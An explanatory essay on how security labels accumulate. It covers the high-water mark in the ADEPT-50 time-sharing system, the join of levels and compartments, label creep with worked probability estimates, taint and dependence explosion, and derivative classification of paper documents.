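# High-water marks and label creep: how security labels accumulate, from ADEPT-50 to AI agents

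## Classification labels and the problem of labelling new files

A high-water mark is a record of the most restrictive security markings on the files a computer session has read so far. Each time the session reads a file, the mark rises if the file's marking requires it, and anything the session writes afterwards carries the mark. The idea grew out of the practice of marking secrets on paper. In the late 1960s, engineers at the System Development Corporation, a California contractor, built it into ADEPT-50, a computer system for handling classified government files. These marks tend to rise higher than the material requires, a problem called label creep. Designers of AI agents, programs in which a language model reads documents and then acts for a user, now face a similar problem.

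### Levels, compartments and clearances

*Multilevel security*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, traces the American markings to an order President Roosevelt signed in March 1940. It let officials mark information Restricted, Confidential or Secret, and President Truman later added Top Secret. The original reasoning was that a leak of Secret information could lead to deaths, and a leak of Top Secret information could lead to many. By the time of *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), a Defense Department task force report, the formal levels were Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The task force counted Unclassified as a fourth level because a computer needs a value to store for a file with no classification.

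A classification level is a prediction of how much damage disclosure would cause. Under a later executive order, summarised by The IT Law Wiki, information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". These terms have no measurable thresholds, so two conscientious officials can put the same page at different levels.

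Levels alone are also too coarse. An officer who works on Top Secret submarine plans should not be able to read Top Secret codebreaking reports. Agencies therefore define compartments, named categories of information that require their own authorization at any level. Ware's example was nuclear information, which the Atomic Energy Commission guarded under the letter Q whether it was Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A document can belong to several compartments, and its reader must be authorized for all of them. A full label consists of a level and a possibly empty set of compartments, as in (Secret, {Crypto}).

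People also have labels, called clearances. A clearance lets its holder see information up to a given level, and the government grants it after an investigation. According to Anderson, the investigation for Secret is a check of FBI fingerprint files, and Top Secret adds five to fifteen years of employment history, an interview and often a polygraph. Weissman (1969), in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, defined a classification as the minimum privilege a reader must have and a clearance as the maximum privilege its holder may use. Equipment can have a clearance too, so a terminal in an unguarded office receives nothing above a low level, regardless of the user's clearance. Ware's task force also required need-to-know, an administrative finding that a person's duties call for the particular information, so a sufficient clearance alone does not entitle anyone to browse.

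Programs read and write information in a computer on people's behalf, so security engineers speak of subjects and objects. A subject is something that acts, such as a user's job, a running program or an AI agent, and an object is something that holds information, such as a file or a message. The same thing can change roles. In ADEPT-50, a text editor on the disk was an unclassified object, but once a user loaded it into a job with a Secret clearance, it ran with that clearance and could work on Secret files.

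### Comparing and combining labels

Subjects and objects carry labels of the same form, so a machine can compare them. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. In symbols, with $l$ for the level and $C$ for the set of compartments, $(l_1, C_1)$ dominates $(l_2, C_2)$ when $l_1 \geq l_2$ and $C_2 \subseteq C_1$. A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's.

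Both conditions have to hold, so in some pairs of labels neither dominates the other. Jordan (1981), in an article on Honeywell's Multics operating system, called such labels "isolated" from each other. He illustrated the scheme with a company's files, where marketing data on an established product might be Confidential, in the Marketing category, and a budget report on a major engineering project might be Secret, in both Budget and Engineering. A manager whose clearance exactly matches the budget report's label has a higher level than the marketing data requires, but she cannot open that data because she lacks the Marketing category.

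Now suppose that a program reads one file labelled (Secret, {Crypto}) and another labelled (Confidential, {Nuclear}), and writes a summary of both. The summary may contain something from each, so its label has to dominate both. The higher of the two levels is Secret. The compartments have to include Crypto for the sake of the first file and Nuclear for the sake of the second. That gives

$$(\text{Secret}, \{\text{Crypto}\}) \sqcup (\text{Confidential}, \{\text{Nuclear}\}) = (\text{Secret}, \{\text{Crypto}, \text{Nuclear}\}).$$

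The operation $\sqcup$, called the join, takes the maximum of the levels and the union of the compartments. The result is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both originals. Any lower level would expose the first file, and dropping either compartment would expose one of the files.

In this example, the join is more restrictive than either input. Someone whose clearance exactly matches one file's label cannot read the summary, because readers must be cleared for both files. As more files are combined, the audience can shrink at each step but never grow. Only an authorized person can lower a secrecy label, through a deliberate decision called declassification.

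A join can still be too low. Ware's task force held that a composite must rank at least as high as its highest part "but, in fact, may be higher". The appendix to its report gives an invented example with two kinds of Secret information, labelled Ann and Betty, which no one with only a Secret clearance may see together. An ordinary join of the two would be Secret with both markings, but the appendix's rule makes the merged file Top Secret, under a new label, Chico. Two facts may reveal something much more sensitive together than either does alone. A formula that uses only levels and compartments cannot detect this, so someone has to foresee the combination and write a special rule for it.

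### Secrecy and integrity

Everything so far concerns secrecy, which is about who may learn something. Integrity is about how far something can be trusted. A stranger's leaflet and a published tide table are both public, but a navigator can rely on the tide table, while the leaflet deserves little trust. Defence money paid for most of the early work on secrecy labels, but Anderson points out that many commercial systems now use levels for integrity, and that safety-critical systems have their own scales of safety integrity.

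Secrecy and integrity labels behave differently when information mixes. A secret report stays secret when someone pastes in a public paragraph, but a reliable calculation becomes doubtful when someone adds a doubtful figure. Labels therefore become more restrictive as secrecy rises or integrity falls, so the integrity rules are the secrecy rules with the direction reversed.

Both concerns appear in a single rule of Multics. As Jordan explained, a user of its stricter access system could write to a file only if the file's classification equalled the user's current clearance. The rule was meant to stop users from copying secrets into lower files, where people with lower clearances could read them, and from altering more highly classified information in higher files.

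### New files that nobody has reviewed

When a computer served only one group of people at a time, its operators could protect secrets by securing the room. They shielded the machine, controlled the door, and ran jobs one after another for users with similar clearances. This was safe but very inconvenient. Anderson recounts that Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force, had to log off from a Confidential system, walk across a yard to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard, and log on to a Secret system more than a dozen times a day.

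A time-sharing computer switches among its users' jobs so quickly that each user, at a separate terminal, seems to have sole use of the machine. Weissman listed how this weakened the old protection: users with different access rights worked at the same time from outside the shielded room, programs with different rights were in memory together, and files of different sensitivity were all accessible at once. He wrote in 1969 that nobody had yet certified a time-sharing system for such use. Ware's task force thought it unwise, for the time being, even to try serving cleared users alongside uncleared ones who dialled in over unprotected lines.

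New files were harder to handle than existing ones, which already had labels, so the system could test whether the user's clearance dominated them. With paper documents, a person who has read the document decides how to mark it. A computer constantly produces sorted copies, merged lists and intermediate results, and Ware's task force was also thinking of more important products, such as calculations of bomber ranges. No official has read these files when the machine stores them, but each needs a label immediately so that the system can determine who may open it.

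Weissman recorded that operations staff feared a buildup of overclassified files, which fewer and fewer people could use, while security officers feared underclassified files, which the wrong people could read. A designer had three broad ways to choose a new file's label: ask the user, inspect the content, or let the file inherit its label from its inputs.

Asking the user to label each new file is closest to the practice with paper documents, and Ware's task force adopted it as the basic rule. The person who directed a computation was responsible for declaring the classification of whatever it produced, and the system was not to accept information, even for temporary use, until it had a declaration. To spare users a question at every step, one declaration could cover a whole session, but a label high enough for the most sensitive information in the session is too high for the rest.

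People also choose labels that are too low or too high. A hurried user declares too low a label, and a Trojan horse may do the same. A Trojan horse is a useful program with hidden code that copies the user's files for the program's author. If the system accepts whatever label a program declares in the user's name, the hidden code can mark a stolen copy Unclassified. People also habitually classify too much. Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), a blog post about a 1976 internal CIA history of classification, argues that too many documents technically meet the standard for classification and should be left unclassified anyway. An intelligence officer might well disagree about which secrets are worth keeping, but if the post is even roughly right, a user who follows the rules to the letter will still overclassify.

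The second option is to have a program examine the new file and work out its sensitivity. Weissman complained that many automatic classification techniques were inaccurate, but his remark is more than half a century old and covers such techniques in general, so it is weak evidence against any particular way of reading text. Better reading would not solve a further problem. According to Anderson, agencies typically put compartments on information that might reveal an intelligence source or method, and the wording often doesn't show what the source was. A ship's sailing date looks the same whether it came from a newspaper or an intercepted message. A program that sees only the date will either underclassify it when it came from the intercept or, as a precaution, overclassify it when it came from the newspaper.

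With inheritance, the system labels a new file without judging its content. It records which files went into the new one and computes a label from theirs. Ware's appendix describes such a procedure for merged files. The computer collects the labels of every file it accessed during the merge, removes duplicates, and applies the merge rules to the rest. The task force meant this to help the user, who still had to confirm the result, and did not expect the computer to find the right label in every circumstance.

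Inheritance can overclassify a file. If a program reads a Top Secret list of agents and writes out only the number of names, the output file is labelled Top Secret even though the number may be harmless. Inheritance can also underclassify a file. A user can type a Top Secret fact from memory into a file whose only inputs were Unclassified, and combined information can be more sensitive than its parts, as with Ann and Betty. But if the inputs are labelled correctly, most errors are overclassification, which a security officer can accept more easily than the people who need the files.

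A fixed label, such as the clearance a Multics user chose when logging in, stays the same however much information its subject or object takes in. A floating label changes as information arrives. ADEPT-50's designers chose inheritance and gave each job a floating label.

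## The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

System Development Corporation began work on ADEPT in January 1967 to demonstrate time-sharing and general-purpose data management in real operations. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the work. In *The ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, Linde, Weissman and Fox describe the system running on an IBM System/360 Model 50 with about 260,000 bytes of main memory and serving around ten jobs at once. A job was everything the machine did for one logged-in user, and could contain up to four programs. By early 1969, four sites in the Washington area, including the Air Force Command Post, ran the system for a combined 80 to 100 hours a week.

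Weissman opened his 1969 paper with a notice that the Defense Department had not approved ADEPT-50 for processing classified information. Schaefer, a mathematician who worked on the project, writes in his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the system was certified and accredited for use in the Pentagon and by part of the intelligence community. The two statements may both be right, since Schaefer gives no date and accreditation for particular users is narrower than general approval.

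### A clearance for each job

Weissman's model gives users, terminals, jobs and files the same three properties. Authority is the level, from Unclassified to Top Secret. Category is the set of compartments, and each installation could define up to sixteen. These two together make up a label in the sense used so far. Franchise is a set of named users and represents need-to-know, so a file's franchise is an access list of the people who may open it.

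Specially cleared staff prepared a deck of punched cards with the clearances of all users and terminals, and the machine read the deck when it started. At login, the system checked the user's name, terminal and password, and then computed a clearance for the new job. With $l$ for the level and $C$ for the set of compartments, the rule was

$$l_{\text{job}} = \min(l_{\text{user}}, l_{\text{terminal}}), \qquad C_{\text{job}} = C_{\text{user}} \cap C_{\text{terminal}}.$$

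The job gets the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels, and only the compartments they share. In Weissman's example, a Top Secret user with seven compartments works at a Secret terminal whose single compartment is not one of the seven, so the job's clearance is Secret with no compartments.

Every program in the job ran with this clearance. The job could open a file if its clearance dominated the file's label and its user was in the file's franchise. Opening a file did not change the clearance, so to label new files the system needed a separate record of what the job had opened.

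### The history equations

ADEPT kept this record as a level $l_h$ and a set of compartments $C_h$, where $h$ stands for history. They started at Unclassified and the empty set. Each time the job opened a file, the system updated both. If the file opened at step $e$ has level $l_e$ and compartments $C_e$, then

$$l_h(e) = \max\big(l_h(e-1),\, l_e\big), \qquad C_h(e) = C_h(e-1) \cup C_e.$$

Each update was a join, so the pair was always the join of the labels of all files the job had opened so far. Weissman called it the high-water mark, after the ring in a bathtub. Neither a maximum nor a union can shrink as files are added, so the mark could not fall while the job lasted. It could not exceed the job's clearance either, because the job could open only files whose labels the clearance dominated.

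When a program created a file, the system labelled the file with the current mark and made the user its only authorized reader. It did this when the program opened the new file and again when the program closed it. The second labelling was necessary because a program could open a file while the mark was low, then read a secret and write it to that file, which would otherwise have kept its low label.

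The mark was a coarse record because ADEPT controlled access to whole files. A program that opened a Top Secret file and used one harmless line raised the mark as much as a program that copied the whole file. But this coarseness helped with information that moves indirectly. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, points out that a program can pass on information without copying it. Suppose an output starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 only if a secret number is 0. Anyone who sees the output learns whether the secret number is 0, although no instruction copied that number. ADEPT gave a new file containing such an output a high enough label without analysing the program, because opening the file with the secret number had already raised the mark.

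The high-water mark also seems to have replaced a cruder rule. According to *Advanced Development Prototype System*, System Development Corporation's January 1969 report to ARPA, ADEPT labelled each new file with the job's full clearance, so a job with a Top Secret clearance produced Top Secret files even if it had opened only Unclassified ones. The mark never exceeds the clearance, so switching to it could lower the labels of new files but never raise them. The date of the switch is uncertain because Schaefer remembers the high-water mark as part of the model that Weissman asked him to formalise in 1967.

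### A session with three inputs

Suppose that a user's job has the clearance (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}). She has three files to read:

- a supply list, labelled (Confidential, ∅)
- a decoded message, labelled (Secret, {Crypto})
- a reactor report, labelled (Top Secret, {Nuclear})

She wants to write a page of notes on each, and no page uses material from more than one file.

She opens the supply list first. The mark rises to (Confidential, ∅), and the supply notes get that label when she closes them. Then she opens the message, which raises the mark to (Secret, {Crypto}), and writes and closes the message notes. Last, she opens the reactor report. The mark rises to (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}), so the reactor notes carry the Crypto compartment even though nothing in them came from the message.

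Now suppose she works in the opposite order. Her reactor notes get the right label, (Top Secret, {Nuclear}). Opening the message then adds Crypto to the mark. Opening the supply list cannot lower the mark, so her notes on that Confidential list are labeled (Top Secret, {Nuclear, Crypto}).

| New file | Label its content needs | Supply list first, each page closed before the next input | Reactor report first, each page closed before the next input | Either order, all pages closed at the end |
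|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply notes | (Confidential, ∅) | (Confidential, ∅) | (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) | (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) |
| Message notes | (Secret, {Crypto}) | (Secret, {Crypto}) | (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) | (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) |
| Reactor notes | (Top Secret, {Nuclear}) | (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) | (Top Secret, {Nuclear}) | (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) |

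The mark at the end of the session is the same in either order, because a maximum and a union do not depend on the order of their inputs. The order does affect the new files, because each one gets the current mark when it closes. If the user leaves all three open until the end, the supply notes get the highest label too, even if she finished writing them before she opened anything secret.

Opening the files from least to most restrictive helps, but no order gives all three pages the right label. Neither the message's label nor the reactor report's dominates the other, so her notes on whichever file she opens second pick up a compartment from the first.

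RECLASS was one of two commands that helped users manage the mark. It let a user raise or lower the job's clearance, but never above the clearance set at login or below the current mark. After opening the supply list, our user could lower her job's clearance to (Confidential, ∅). The system would then refuse to open the message or the reactor report, so she could not raise the label of her supply notes by mistake. Once she had closed the notes, she could raise the clearance again.

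RECLASS could prevent a rise in the mark but could not undo one. To lower the mark, the user had to log out and log in again, which created a new job with an empty history. If the user logged in separately for each input, all three pages would get the right label. But each login used up a one-time password, and a user had at most 64 before security staff had to issue more.

The SECURITY command printed the current mark at the user's terminal about every 100 lines, or only when the user asked. Many of ADEPT's terminals were typewriters, so the printed mark served as a classification stamp on the paper as well as a reminder to the user.

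### Weissman's verdict and the costs

Weissman called the method "a clever heuristic". It relied on the observation that most new files are made from existing ones. He judged that it rarely underclassified a file but tended to overclassify files created late in a job. The overclassification follows from the equations, as the session shows. His claim about underclassification is harder to assess because he gave no counts from live use.

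Weissman estimated that ADEPT's security controls took about 5 percent of the project's effort and made up about 10 percent of the system's 50,000 instructions. In normal operation they used 1 or 2 percent of the processor's time. These figures cover all the controls, including the login procedure, the audit log and the checks on input and output. The high-water mark can have accounted for very little of the processor time. ADEPT stored a set of compartments as 16 bits, so updating the mark took one comparison of levels and one logical OR each time a job opened a file.

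The control that took the most time was the check on programs for input and output, at 5 to 10 milliseconds per call. Weissman thought the net overhead of security might even be zero or negative, because his team had used the audit records to find many easy ways to speed up the system.

He was less satisfied with the code's structure. His team had wanted to keep the security controls in an isolated part of the system, where reviewers could check them thoroughly, but some ended up scattered through other parts. This lengthened testing and lowered confidence in the system.

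His accounting also left out users' time. A file with too high a label adds no work for the computer, but a colleague who needs the file has to find someone to lower the label or do without it.

### Writing to an existing file

The history equations set labels only for new files. The model treated the labels of existing files as given constants. But a job can also write to an existing file, so the published rules need a test for whether a job that has read secrets may write to an existing file with a lower label.

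ADEPT distinguished reading from writing when it checked a file's franchise, since the owner could let one person only read a file and another both read and write it. For both reading and writing, the label check required the job's clearance to dominate the file's label and did not use the high-water mark.

The user who read the supply list first has closed her supply notes, so they are now an existing file with the label (Confidential, ∅). After reading the reactor report, she reopens the notes. The system grants access because her job's clearance dominates Confidential and she owns the file. She adds a figure from the report and closes the file. Under the published rules, closing a file changes its label only if the file is new, so the notes stay Confidential even though they now contain a Top Secret figure.

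A test that requires the job's clearance to dominate the file's label is backwards for secrecy when the job is writing. It lets the job write to files below its clearance, which the Multics rule forbade, and stops it from writing to files above its clearance, where a secret would be no easier to read.

A Trojan horse could exploit the gap without the user's knowledge. Its author first creates an Unclassified public file that anyone can write to. ADEPT did not check names on public files, so the franchise did not block access. The author then persuades a user with a high clearance to run the Trojan horse. The program reads a secret file, opens the public file and copies the secret into it. Each step passes ADEPT's published tests. Later the author logs in with a low clearance and reads the public file.

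The practical effect of this depended on how often users wrote to existing files. They probably did so often, since ADEPT's data management programs included tools for updating and maintaining data bases. The audit log recorded which files a job opened, and a security officer could have searched it for suspicious patterns, but only after the information had moved.

Denning gives a general condition that makes the gap precise. If a program combines information from objects $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and writes the result to an object $b$, the system is secure only if

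$$\text{label}(b) \ \text{dominates} \ \text{label}(a_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \text{label}(a_n).$$

A system can meet this condition in two ways. If $b$ has a floating label, the system can raise the label until the condition holds. If $b$ has a fixed label that is too low, the system has to refuse the write, as the Bell-LaPadula model of the 1970s did. ADEPT raised the labels of new files, but its published rules neither raise the label of an existing file nor refuse the write. Denning includes ADEPT-50 in a list of systems that meet "some or all" of her requirements, and under these rules it met only some.

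### Schaefer's account of the users

In 1967 and 1968 Schaefer travelled to the Pentagon almost every week to help convert classified data bases, working with users at the National Military Command System Support Center, one of ADEPT's four Washington sites. He recalls that the high-water mark confused and frustrated them. The worst problem, in his account, was that a user would create or modify a file, close it, and then find that nobody else could open it.

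He gives two causes. A new file took the join of the labels of everything the user had opened in the session, as in Weissman's equations. Its access list also became the intersection of the access lists of all those files. Suppose Lee, Mora and Park may read one file, and Mora, Quinn and Reyes may read another. If a user opens both and then creates a new file, only Mora may read it. After a few more inputs, usually only the new file's creator could read it.

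Weissman's paper gives a different rule for access lists. A new file belonged to its creator alone, and Weissman saw no need to keep a history of franchises. The immediate result was much the same, since only the creator could open the file. The owner could then add others to the list, but they still needed clearances that dominated the file's label.

The creator could always reopen the file from the same job, because the mark never exceeded the job's clearance. But if she logged in at a terminal with a lower clearance, her new job would have a lower clearance too, and the system would refuse to open the file.

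The two accounts also differ on modified files, and this difference affects the write-down gap. Schaefer says that modified files became more restrictive, as new files did. If that is right, the system raised an existing file's label when someone changed it, which closed at least part of the gap. But then, if a user corrected a typing error in a widely read Confidential file late in a session, most of its readers could lose access to it.

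Weissman is the better source on ADEPT's 1969 design. He directed the work and published a detailed description of the rules while the system was in use. Schaefer wrote decades later and may have merged different versions. The January 1969 report to ARPA lists several releases within a few months, so both accounts could be accurate for different releases. The published rules have the gap, but they don't show whether every installed version had it.

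Schaefer's account of the frustration is more reliable because it does not depend on which rule was in force. The older rule gave each new file the job's full clearance, so labels would have been at least as high and users would have had the same complaint. The account is still one person's memory, with no figures for how many files became inaccessible or how much work was lost.

A file's owner could correct its label with the CHANGE command, which could alter any of the file's access controls. ADEPT did not reserve the command for the security officer, so an owner could lower an overclassified label without asking anyone, although the audit log recorded the change. The system could not check whether the owner had read the file carefully before lowering its label or had lowered it just so a colleague could see the file.

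## Why labels keep rising, in computers and on paper

ADEPT would have overclassified files even with careful users and faultless code, because the join itself makes labels drift upward. The same thing happens wherever people or machines label new material by its sources, including on paper.

### What a join leaves out

A job's mark cannot fall, because each update is a join. If a job opens one Top Secret file and then a hundred Unclassified ones, its mark is still Top Secret.

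The join also ignores how much of an input reached the output, even when a system labels single values instead of whole files. Zheng and Myers state the usual rule for programs in *Dynamic Security Labels and Static Information Flow Control*: the sum $x + y$ gets the join of the labels of $x$ and $y$. Under the same rule, if a program multiplies a secret number by zero, the result gets the secret's label, even though it is always zero and reveals nothing about the secret.

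Commercial systems have used such rules too. Oracle's *Information Label Adjudication* describes how the system labels the result when a user merges two pieces of labelled data, such as files or parts of a window's contents. The system computes the new label from the values and bit patterns assigned to the two original labels, a process the documentation calls "floating" one label with the other. Because the calculation doesn't consider the amount of data, pasting one word from a document has the same effect on the label as pasting forty pages.

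A system that cannot tell which lines of a file a program used must treat the program as having used the most sensitive one. Averaging the labels would keep them from rising this way, but a file with one Top Secret line among a thousand harmless ones would then be labeled close to Unclassified, and anyone could read the Top Secret line.

The mark has a ceiling. ADEPT had four levels and at most sixteen compartments, so a mark that starts at Unclassified with no compartments can rise at most 19 times in a session, three times by level and sixteen by compartment. It rises fewer times if one file adds several levels or compartments at once. The job's clearance usually sets a lower ceiling. The user with three input files, who was cleared for Top Secret and two compartments, could have seen at most five rises, and her mark reached the top in three. After that, every new file gets the most restrictive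 label the job can produce.

### How fast a mark rises

How soon a job reaches its ceiling depends on what it reads. Suppose that 2 percent of the files on a system are Top Secret, and that a job picks each file it opens at random, independently of the others. The chance that none of $n$ files is Top Secret is $0.98^n$, so the mark has reached Top Secret with probability

$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

This is about 18 percent after 10 files, 51 percent after 35 and 87 percent after 100.

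The effect on new files is easier to see if the job writes one new file after each file it opens, using only material from the file it has just opened. Of 100 new files, two on average need a Top Secret label. The mark gives that label to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.98^n\right) \approx 57.5$$

of them on average, so more than half of the new files have too high a level.

Compartments build up in the same way. If each of the sixteen compartments appears on 1 percent of the files, then after 100 random reads the chance that the mark includes any particular compartment is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. The mark therefore includes about ten compartments on average. A colleague would need authorization for all ten to read the next file the job creates, even if none of the files it read had more than one.

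Logging out clears a job's mark, but the files it wrote keep their labels and become inputs to other jobs. Creep can therefore continue across sessions that are each quite short. Suppose that 1 percent of an original set of files is Top Secret, and that every file in the next generation comes from a job that read three random files from the previous one. If $p_k$ is the Top Secret share in generation $k$, then

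$$p_{k+1} = 1 - (1 - p_k)^3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_k = 1 - 0.99^{3^k}.$$

| Generation | Original files behind each new file | Share labelled Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 | 24% |
| 4 | 81 | 56% |
| 5 | 243 | 91% |

While the share of Top Secret files is small, it almost triples at each step, because each new file draws on three earlier ones and becomes Top Secret if any of them is. By the fifth generation, a file stays below Top Secret only if none of the 243 original files behind it was Top Secret.

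The same model gives a rough estimate of how much declassification would stop the growth. If reviewers lower a fraction $d$ of the Top Secret labels in each new generation before anyone uses the files, the share becomes $(1-d)\left(1-(1-p_k)^3\right)$. When the share is small, this is about $3(1-d)p_k$, so the share shrinks only if $d$ is more than two-thirds. If reviewers lower half of the labels, the share still grows and settles at about 38 percent.

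These calculations assume random reading, and real work differs from that in several ways. Most importantly, people read in clusters. In an office where 2 percent of the jobs do only Top Secret work and the rest never touch it, 2 percent of all reads are Top Secret, as in the first example, but only 2 percent of the marks ever reach Top Secret, however long the other jobs run. People also reopen the same few files all day, and rereading a file doesn't raise the mark. Access rules keep many users away from the most sensitive files, and a user who knows the system can leave those files until last.

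Other habits make creep worse than the random model predicts. If everyone in an office consults the same Top Secret schedule each morning, every mark is at Top Secret before work begins. Programs that collect material from everywhere are also badly affected. *Multilevel security* mentions that multilevel systems prevented agencies from building a search engine across all their Top Secret compartmented data. An index of that data would need a label that is the join of every compartment in it, and hardly anyone would be cleared to use it.

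### Label creep and its relatives

Weissman described this drift in 1969 but did not name it. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a 2003 survey by Sabelfeld and Myers of three decades of research, says that the effect of steadily increasing labels "is known as label creep". The survey cites a 1982 textbook by Denning for the observation that results tend to get labels that are too sensitive for their intended use.

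Sabelfeld and Myers explain why a label has to stay high even after a program has finished with a secret. In their example, which resembles Denning's program that passes on a secret without copying it, the program changes a public variable only if a secret variable has a certain value. A system that checks the program as it runs can catch the change, because it tracks when a secret controls part of the program. But if the program never makes the change, the system has nothing to check, and the unchanged variable still reveals the secret.

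To catch this case, the system would need to know what the program might have changed on the path it did not take. That means examining every possible path, which Sabelfeld and Myers consider infeasible while a program is running. The safe alternative is to keep the program's label high for the rest of the run and treat everything it later reads from its variables as secret. Labels on stored data can also rise, because when a program puts a value into a variable that has a different label, the system keeps the higher of the two.

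They conclude that label creep makes systems of this kind "too restrictive to be generally useful". They offer no measurements for this, and their survey favours an alternative, analysing programs before running them. But their example shows that some of the creep comes from closing a real leak, which a system would reopen if it simply let labels fall again.

In operating systems, label creep also affected shared software. Anderson describes a "label explosion", in which a system component collects so many labels that no single user or program may access it. Engineers then moved such components into the trusted computing base, the part of a system whose failure could break the security policy. It grew to include much of the operating system, along with utilities, window software and database software, so evaluators had more code to check and could be less sure of the result.

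Label creep can also stop a program partway through its work. In Anderson's example, a process has read files marked Secret Crypto and keeps temporary files with the same marking. When it reads a Secret Nuclear file, its label becomes Secret Crypto Nuclear. If the system forbids writing to files with less restrictive labels, the process can no longer write to its own temporary files. Most applications were not written to cope with losing access mid-task.

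#### Taint explosion

Security researchers face the same problem when they trace data through a program. They mark an input as tainted, and an analysis tool marks every value that the program computes from it. Taint explosion occurs when so many values are marked that the marks no longer distinguish anything.

Labels often spread because programs use tainted values to look up other values. A keyboard driver, for example, may use the number of the pressed key to find a letter in a table. If a taint-tracking tool does not taint the letter, it loses track of what the user typed, but if it taints everything looked up with a tainted number, the marks spread into large parts of the system that have little to do with the typing.

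In *Pointless Tainting?* (2009), Slowinska and Bos tested whether this second policy could detect keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a user types. They found that the policy itself created the conditions for false alarms. Most of the fixes they examined were impractical or weakened detection, and they concluded that the method was fundamentally unsuitable for finding keyloggers automatically. Their result applies to one way of propagating taint and does not rule out more selective methods.

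#### Dependence explosion

Investigators reconstruct a break-in from audit logs, which record the files each process read and wrote. The logs usually don't show which input affected which output, so investigators must assume each output could depend on anything the process read earlier. For a browser or mail program that runs for days, that means a huge number of possible connections.

Suppose a process reads a file and then writes a file, a thousand times over, and each output depends only on the input just before it. There are 1,000 real dependencies. If we assume from the log that each output depends on every earlier input, we get $1 + 2 + \cdots + 1000 = 500{,}500$ dependencies, about 99.8% of which are false. The high-water mark relies on the same assumption about a session, but keeps only the join of the files' labels and discards the list of files.

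In *LogGC* (2013), Lee, Zhang and Xu modified programs in a few places so that the log separated one piece of work from the next, and they deleted records that could no longer matter to an investigation. This made logs about 14 times smaller on ordinary users' machines and 37 times smaller on servers, without making the investigations they tested less accurate. These figures combine the effects of finer records and deletion, so they don't directly measure how many dependencies were false.

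The drift causes different problems in these uses. In ADEPT, colleagues lost access to files. A taint tool gives false alarms, and an overlong list of dependencies wastes an investigator's time but doesn't block anyone's access.

### The same drift on paper

Officials also label most new documents by inheritance. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, distinguishes original from derivative classification. In original classification, an authorized official decides that new information needs protection. In derivative classification, someone incorporates, paraphrases or restates information that is already classified and carries its markings over to the new document. That person needs no authority to classify and must respect the original decision.

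Derivative decisions far outnumber original ones. For fiscal year 2016, the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the American classification system, reported about 39,000 original decisions and about 55 million derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. At that ratio, what happens when people copy markings matters a great deal. Agencies supplied the counts, which do not measure how many of the decisions were wrong.

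Under the order, a new document that draws on several sources also gets the latest of their declassification dates. A memo that uses one source due for declassification in 2030 and another due in 2045 stays classified until 2045, unless someone reviews it earlier.

Under the order, an original classifier who has significant doubt about the need to classify something should leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level should choose the lower level. A high-water mark works the opposite way, because a file's label has to cover anything that might have entered the file. Similarly, a derivative writer who thinks a source's marking is too high still has to copy it unless she successfully challenges it.

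#### Whole documents and portions

Paper documents can also be labeled as a whole, like files in ADEPT. A document's overall marking has to be as high as that of its most sensitive part. If that is the only marking, a writer who borrows a harmless paragraph can't tell that it is harmless, so she has to give her new document the source's full marking. The next writer who borrows from her document has the same problem.

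Portion marking reduces this problem. The author puts a mark, such as (U) for Unclassified or (TS) for Top Secret, in front of each paragraph. Later writers carry over only the marks of the paragraphs they use. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to show which portions of a classified document are classified and at what level.

Suppose a writer borrows one random paragraph from each of three reports, and each report has one Top Secret paragraph and nineteen Unclassified ones. If the reports have only overall markings, her new document is certain to be marked Top Secret. With portion marks, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14 percent, which is the chance that she borrowed at least one Top Secret paragraph.

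Computer systems were slow to offer anything similar. More than two decades after ADEPT, Picciotto and Vukelich wrote in *Fine Grained Labeling* (1991) that even trusted systems with many security features labeled and controlled access to whole files only. A user could type portion marks into a document, but the system's access checks still used the file's label.

Portion marking depends on the author's care. If she gives every paragraph the document's overall level to save time, the marks look precise but carry no more information than a stamp on the cover. Marking smaller units reduces the number of unrelated inputs that share a label, but a paragraph that summarises several sources still needs the join of their labels.

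#### Classification by compilation

Sometimes a document deserves a higher label than any of its parts. Ware's task force foresaw this with its invented labels Ann and Betty. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

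Anderson gives several examples. An agency might be happy to release any one satellite photograph, but the whole collection would reveal what its satellites can do and what the agency has been interested in over the years. An unclassified program that searches an unclassified online forum might produce a list of terror suspects, which could be classified. Even the location of food stores can become sensitive shortly before a conflict, because it may reveal where an army plans to go.

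In these cases the content warrants the higher label, so the increase is not label creep. Creep starts when someone takes the compilation apart. If someone removes one harmless photograph from a Secret collection that has only an overall marking, the next user will treat the photograph as Secret. The join that combines labels has no inverse, so the photograph's own label can't be worked out from the collection's label. Unless the original label was kept, someone has to look at the photograph again.

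Portion marks can also produce a label that is too low. Each paragraph of a classified compilation may correctly be marked (U), so a writer who copies all of them could reproduce the secret in a document with no classification. The compilation needs a note explaining why the whole is more sensitive than its parts.

### Drift from the rule and drift from incentives

Derivative classification and high-water marks can overclassify material even if every original label is correct and everyone follows the rules. Officials can also choose too high an original label because it suits them. These two causes of overclassification call for different remedies.

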